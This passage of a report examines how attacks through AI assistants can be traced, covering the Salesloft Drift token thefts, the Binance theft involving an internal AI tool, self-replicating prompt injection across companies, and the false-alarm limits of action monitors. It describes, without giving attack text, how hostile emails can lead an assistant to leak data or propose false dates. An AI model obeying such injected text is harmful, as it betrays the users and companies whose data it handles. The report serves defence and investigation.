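| The model provider | The requests that arrived under the company's account | Where each passage came from, unless the application labelled it |
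| The author of a tool | Calls to the tool, if the author also hosts it | The rest of the session |
| The website's host | Who edited the page, and from where | Which assistants later obeyed the text |

Here the host's record would bring the investigator closest to the attacker, but the employee's company has no contract with the host. The company may need a court order to get the record, possibly from a court in another country, and the host may delete its logs before the order arrives.

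Tracing an attack through a chain of companies is even harder. Suppose the supplier's assistant had received the hostile text from a customer's assistant, which had received it from another company's, and so on. Each company can identify only the account that wrote to it, and if the prompt is self-replicating, that account nearly always belongs to another victim. To trace the text back through five companies, an investigator needs all five to have kept the right record and to be willing to share it. If each does so 70% of the time, independently of the others, the investigator can trace the whole chain only 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

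Investigators link attacks by what they have in common, such as a server or malicious code. The text of a prompt injection is weak evidence of a link, because anyone who reads it can reuse it. Two companies that find the same sentence in their mail may have the same attacker, or two attackers who copied the same source. Writing style helps little when a language model may have written the text. The address that receives the stolen data is a better clue, since the attacker has to be able to read what arrives there.

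### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to turn visitors into sales leads. Drift held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts with other services, mainly the customer database Salesforce and, in some cases, Google mailboxes.

The attackers were inside Salesloft's systems months before they used those tokens. Security Boulevard's *UNC6395 Hackers Accessed Systems via a GitHub Account, Salesloft Says* (2025) describes an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response company, which found that the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub between March and June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and explored Salesloft's and Drift's systems. They then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens. Salesloft did not say how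 they got into the GitHub account.

According to Google's report on the case, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attackers stole data from customers between 8 August and at least 18 August 2025. They counted the records in each Salesforce table and exported large numbers of them, then searched the exports for passwords and cloud keys that might give them access to other systems. On 9 August they also used Drift's email tokens to get into a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Only mailboxes that a customer had connected to Drift were at risk.

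The Drift breach was a token theft rather than a prompt injection. The attackers used the chat agent's tokens with their own software, so they did not need to mislead the agent's model.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though fewer may have lost data. Salesforce said only that the thefts had affected a "small number of customers".

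Customers learned the extent of the breach in stages. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect the two products but did not mention the token theft, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). Google published a report on 26 August that at first covered only Salesforce. Two days later Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised, and disclosed the mailbox access from 19 days earlier.

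The attackers deleted their query jobs, the records of the exports they had run. The separate event logs remained, so customers could still see which queries had run under Drift's name. Google also published 20 network addresses and four user-agent strings, the names by which software identifies itself to a service. Eighteen of the addresses were exits from Tor, a network that hides where a connection began. Two of the strings were the default names of common Python software, which many legitimate programs also use. Customers could use these details to check whether the same campaign had reached their data, but could learn very little from them about who the attackers were.

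### A label and a rival claim

Google called the attackers UNC6395. "UNC" is Google's shorthand for an uncategorised threat group, according to KrebsOnSecurity. The label means that analysts attribute a set of actions to the same actor, whose identity may be unknown. A customer could search its logs for UNC6395's addresses without knowing who the attackers were.

ShinyHunters, an extortion group, first claimed responsibility and later denied targeting Salesforce support cases, according to teiss' *Hackers exploit Salesloft integration to steal Salesforce data*. On 28 August a Telegram channel appeared whose name combined those of ShinyHunters and two other groups, Scattered Spider and LAPSUS$. Its members repeatedly claimed responsibility for the theft but gave no details. Google's Austin Larsen told KrebsOnSecurity that they seemed to know only what the press had reported, and that no compelling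 evidence connected the theft to ShinyHunters or another known group.

Better evidence came after Larsen's comment. In mid-September, ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen 1.5 billion records from 760 companies (Dissent, 2025, *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks*). The group shared a text file listing source code folders, and a source told the news site BleepingComputer that the record counts were accurate, according to TechRadar's *Hackers claim they stole 1.5 billion Salesforce records from hundreds of companies*. ITPro's *The Salesloft hackers claim they have 1.5 billion compromised Salesforce records* adds that the claim fits Google's analysis, because both list the same Salesforce tables. The match is weak evidence, since Google had published the table names three weeks earlier.

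The folder list is more persuasive if it is genuine, because an outsider would not normally know how Salesloft organised its code. But it would show only that the group had seen the list, which its members could have bought or received from whoever broke in.

The FBI's alert of 12 September, *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025), named no person or country behind UNC6395. It kept UNC6395 separate from UNC6040, a group that had tricked employees by phone into connecting a malicious application to Salesforce. Some of UNC6040's victims later received extortion emails "allegedly" from ShinyHunters. The FBI's list of addresses and user-agent strings for UNC6395 is identical to Google's, so the alert should not count as a second, independent finding.

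By July 2026, some analysts had moved closer to the ShinyHunters explanation. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) groups the Drift thefts with other campaigns that used methods commonly associated with ShinyHunters. One was a November 2025 attack through Gainsight, another company whose software connects to Salesforce. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* reports that ShinyHunters used secrets from the Drift thefts in that attack. If so, the group had at least some of what UNC6395 took. Similar methods are weaker evidence of a link, because one group can copy another.

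Even a proven link to ShinyHunters might not identify a person. Google gives separate labels to groups that use the name, partly because some may be impersonators, according to TechNadu's *Mandiant Reports ShinyHunters Extortion Tactics, Vishing, and SSO Compromise Target Cloud Environments*. The name can also change hands. Cybernews' *Feds say ransom negotiator actually ran ShinyHunters extortion site* (2026) describes a teenager who took control of the name in September 2026, days after Dutch police had arrested another suspected member. The police had read private messages in that suspect's accounts, which led them to other suspects. The arrests came more than a year after the Drift thefts and are not evidence of who carried those out, but they illustrate how seized accounts and cooperating suspects can help investigators get from a group's name to individuals when an audit log cannot.

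### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 attackers stole about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) is the fullest summary of Binance's report. In June, an engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs software on Macs. Binance's security team noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned the engineer's role and the names of colleagues who worked on the company's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency.

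In September, a supposed project director approached a different engineer through a job-hunting site. After two interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test onto a company computer. The test contained malware that Binance's security software did not recognise. On 20 October the attackers used this computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take over two other engineers' machines. One belonged to the engineer from the June incident and held a token for deploying software. Nine days later the attackers used stolen credentials to run a malicious script, which reached the service that signs Binance's transactions.

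Head Topics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* points out that Binance has not said what the AI tool was or how the attackers used it to take control of the machines. The company's phrase, "compromised internal AI tooling", could describe an injected instruction, a trojaned component, an ordinary software fault, or a tool that carried out requests a logged-in engineer was allowed to make. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a "flaw" in the tool, but the statements it quotes from Binance do not mention one. The theft is therefore a reason to limit what internal AI tools can access, but it is not yet a confirmed case of prompt injection.

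#### The case against North Korea

The FBI blamed North Korea within two days. Its statement of 31 October, quoted in Financial Express' *What is TraderTraitor?* (2026), called the activity TraderTraitor, the FBI's name for a North Korean hacking operation. The FBI had already blamed TraderTraitor for stealing $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025. Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, rejected the accusation as "absurd rhetoric" and a political provocation, according to KBC's *North Korea denies being behind record $6.3bn Binance hack*.

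The FBI did not publish the evidence for its conclusion (Monitorul de Galati, *FBI confirmă implicarea Coreei de Nord în jaful de 6,3 miliarde*, 2026). It said it had seen TraderTraitor actors converting the stolen assets into the cryptocurrency Ethereum, but it could only say this if it had already identified the actors. Outsiders can check two other kinds of evidence.

One clue is where the stolen money goes. Most cryptocurrency transfers appear on public ledgers, so analysts can follow stolen coins and see whether they reach accounts connected with earlier thefts. Ari Redbord of the tracing company TRM Labs told the Associated Press that analysts can do this in real time (*FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack*, 2026).

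The other is the method, because fake interviews and malicious coding tests resemble two known North Korean campaigns, although Binance has not tied the theft to either, according to Free Press Journal's *How Did Binance Get Hacked?*. Binance also said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks during 2026, many of them similar (The Block, 2026). After seeing so many, Binance may be right to suspect another, but it may also be quick to blame North Korea for any fake interview. A comparison with Bybit also depends on how strong the evidence is in that case.

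The FBI's attribution is probably right. The bureau worked with the Secret Service and tax investigators, and it may have evidence that it can't reveal without exposing its methods. But readers have to trust the FBI for the decisive step in the attribution. North Korea's denial is weak evidence against it, because the country has consistently denied such accusations and would presumably do so even if they were true.

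If a company's assistant leaks mail, the evidence is likely to look more like that in the Drift case than the evidence in a cryptocurrency theft. Stolen coins have to move before anyone can spend them, and each move may leave a public record, whereas a thief can read a stolen contract without leaving any further trace.

### Ten hostile actions in a million

Both investigations began with a theft that somebody had noticed. Finding hostile actions that nobody has reported is harder, because they are so rare. Suppose a mail service handles 1,000,000 actions by assistants, of which 10 are hostile, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

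999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Even if the detector catches all 10 hostile actions, only about one alert in 1,000 is real. Checking every alert, at five minutes each, would take one analyst about five months of full-time work. In the table, the number of hostile actions stays at 10 and the detector's false alarm rate varies.

| Harmless actions wrongly flagged | False alarms | Largest possible share of alerts that are real |
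|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

At its 1.73% false-alarm rate, Pallakonda and colleagues' tool-call monitor would raise about 17,300 false alarms. A detector for a large service must be far more precise, or must combine several kinds of evidence before it alerts anyone.

The large number of actions also makes it hard to see that the victims are connected. Suppose the 10 hostile actions are spread across 10 companies, one at each, and each company has 100,000 actions in total. Each company then has one real alert among about 1,000 false ones, and no reason to pick it out. If the companies compared their lists of alerts, they might notice that one unfamiliar address had received data from all ten. This would not prove an attack, because a popular new booking site might also appear on every list. An attacker can prevent such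 a match by using a different address for each victim.

### What better identity records would add

Several proposals would make it easier to trace an assistant's actions to a known system or person. The Drift and Binance cases are useful tests of these proposals because the attackers used genuine credentials in both.

**A separate identity for each assistant** distinguishes its actions from the employee's. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, described earlier, works this way. Drift already had something similar in Salesforce, where customers could look up the activity of the "Drift connection user". This helped them find out what data had been taken, but not who took it, because the thief had acted under Drift's identity.

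**Signed delegation** records who authorised an assistant. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and the related login standard OpenID Connect. One token would identify the user and another the assistant. A third, the delegation token, would link them and state what the assistant may do. A digital signature would let the supplier's mail service, for example, check that the employee had authorised this assistant to change delivery dates. If a hostile email then made the assistant propose a false date, the signature would still be valid, because it proves only that the employee delegated the task.

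In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) suggest giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, and making information about that instance available to those who deal with it. An investigator could then find out which company ran the assistant that sent a hostile message and whom to ask for its records. In a chain of five companies, this could save a lot of time at each step, but it would not make any of them keep the records or hand them over.

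In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST asked for comments on a project to apply existing identity standards to agents, including how to log their actions and link those actions to a human's authorisation. A common format would help an investigator combine records from a mail service and an assistant's maker, but the concept paper does not require either of them to adopt one.

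| Remedy | What it would have shown about Drift | What it would have shown about Binance |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | That requests came under Drift's name, which customers could already see | Whether the AI tool or an engineer's account took control of the other machines |
| Signed delegation | Which customer had authorised Drift, and perhaps that bulk exports exceeded the permission | Whose authority the AI tool was using, probably that of the engineer whose computer the attackers controlled |
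| ID for the AI system | Little, because the attackers used their own software and not the chat agent | Which session of the tool to examine, and who ran it |
| Common log standards | The same activity in a consistent form across hundreds of customers | A clearer sequence of events between the AI tool and the engineers' computers |
| Incident sharing | That many thefts belonged to one campaign | Where the money was going, and whether other companies had met the same fake recruiter |

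None of the entries identifies an attacker. The identity remedies would have led investigators to Drift, its customers or Binance's engineers, all of whom were victims. The remedies would still be worth having, because investigators could use them to rule out the wrong suspects and perhaps to answer the question Binance has left open about its AI tool.

Two related measures could have made the stolen tokens harder to use. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* passes on the identity company Okta's recommendation to restrict the addresses from which a service accepts requests and to use a standard called DPoP. DPoP requires the application to prove on each request that it holds a private key, so a token is useless by itself. The Drift attackers had been inside the cloud environment where Drift kept its tokens, so they might have taken the keys as well.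 An address restriction would have blocked the requests that came through Tor and left a record of them.

### Sharing what each victim knows

In these two cases, sharing information about the incidents helped more than any identity scheme. Google's list let Drift customers recognise the same campaign in their own logs. After the Binance theft, the FBI circulated cryptocurrency addresses and asked exchanges to block transactions linked to them. Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, mostly on the first day. Speed matters more here than identifying the thief, because an exchange can freeze a payment without knowing whether the account's owner is North Korean.

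Sharing information can also spread mistakes. Microsoft withdrew two network addresses from its 2026 report after discovering that they belonged to a researcher who was studying the attacks. A company that had already searched its logs for those addresses might have mistaken the researcher for a thief. In its alert, the FBI warns recipients to investigate such details before acting on them.

Attributions can also lose their caveats as a report passes from one organisation to the next. Microsoft described activity that overlapped with methods commonly associated with ShinyHunters. RH-ISAC's *ShinyHunters Abusing OAuth to Compromise SaaS Apps* (2026), a summary for members of a retail and hospitality security group, calls it a ShinyHunters campaign. Someone who read both might think that two organisations had reached the same firm conclusion. A shared report should give the original source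 of each finding and separate the observed facts from the suspected attacker's name.

To trace injected text, companies would need to share the message, its source and the address to which it tried to send data. They can do this without revealing the other mail that the assistant read. Publishing the full attack text would let other attackers copy it. Sharing it only within a restricted group is safer, though it may still leak.

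### The privacy objection

Records that trace an assistant's actions to a person also show what that person does. A mail provider or government with access to them could see who asked an assistant to contact a journalist, a doctor or a trade union. Honest users would lose privacy, and the records would still list a thief using a stolen token under somebody else's name. A central store of identities would also attract thieves, as Drift's store of tokens did.

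Supporters can reply that a record need not reveal the user's name to everyone. The supplier could see a random identifier and proof that an authorised employee was behind the request, while the employer kept the link to the person and disclosed it only under a court order. IDs could also be limited to actions with serious consequences. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most warranted where an AI system could have a large impact, for example by making payments or contacting real people.

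These replies work better for companies than for private users. An employer already knows who its employees are and holds their mail, so an identifier for the assistant adds little new surveillance if outsiders cannot decode it. Private users would have to trust a provider or the state with the link between the identifier and their name. The limit that Chan and colleagues suggest would also exempt very little of their activity, because a mail assistant mostly contacts people. For private users, it seems better to identify the assistant and the company that runs it, and to leave out the user's name unless the law already requires it. Omitting the name would make little difference to attribution in cases like Drift, where the customers were already known and the records did not name the thief.
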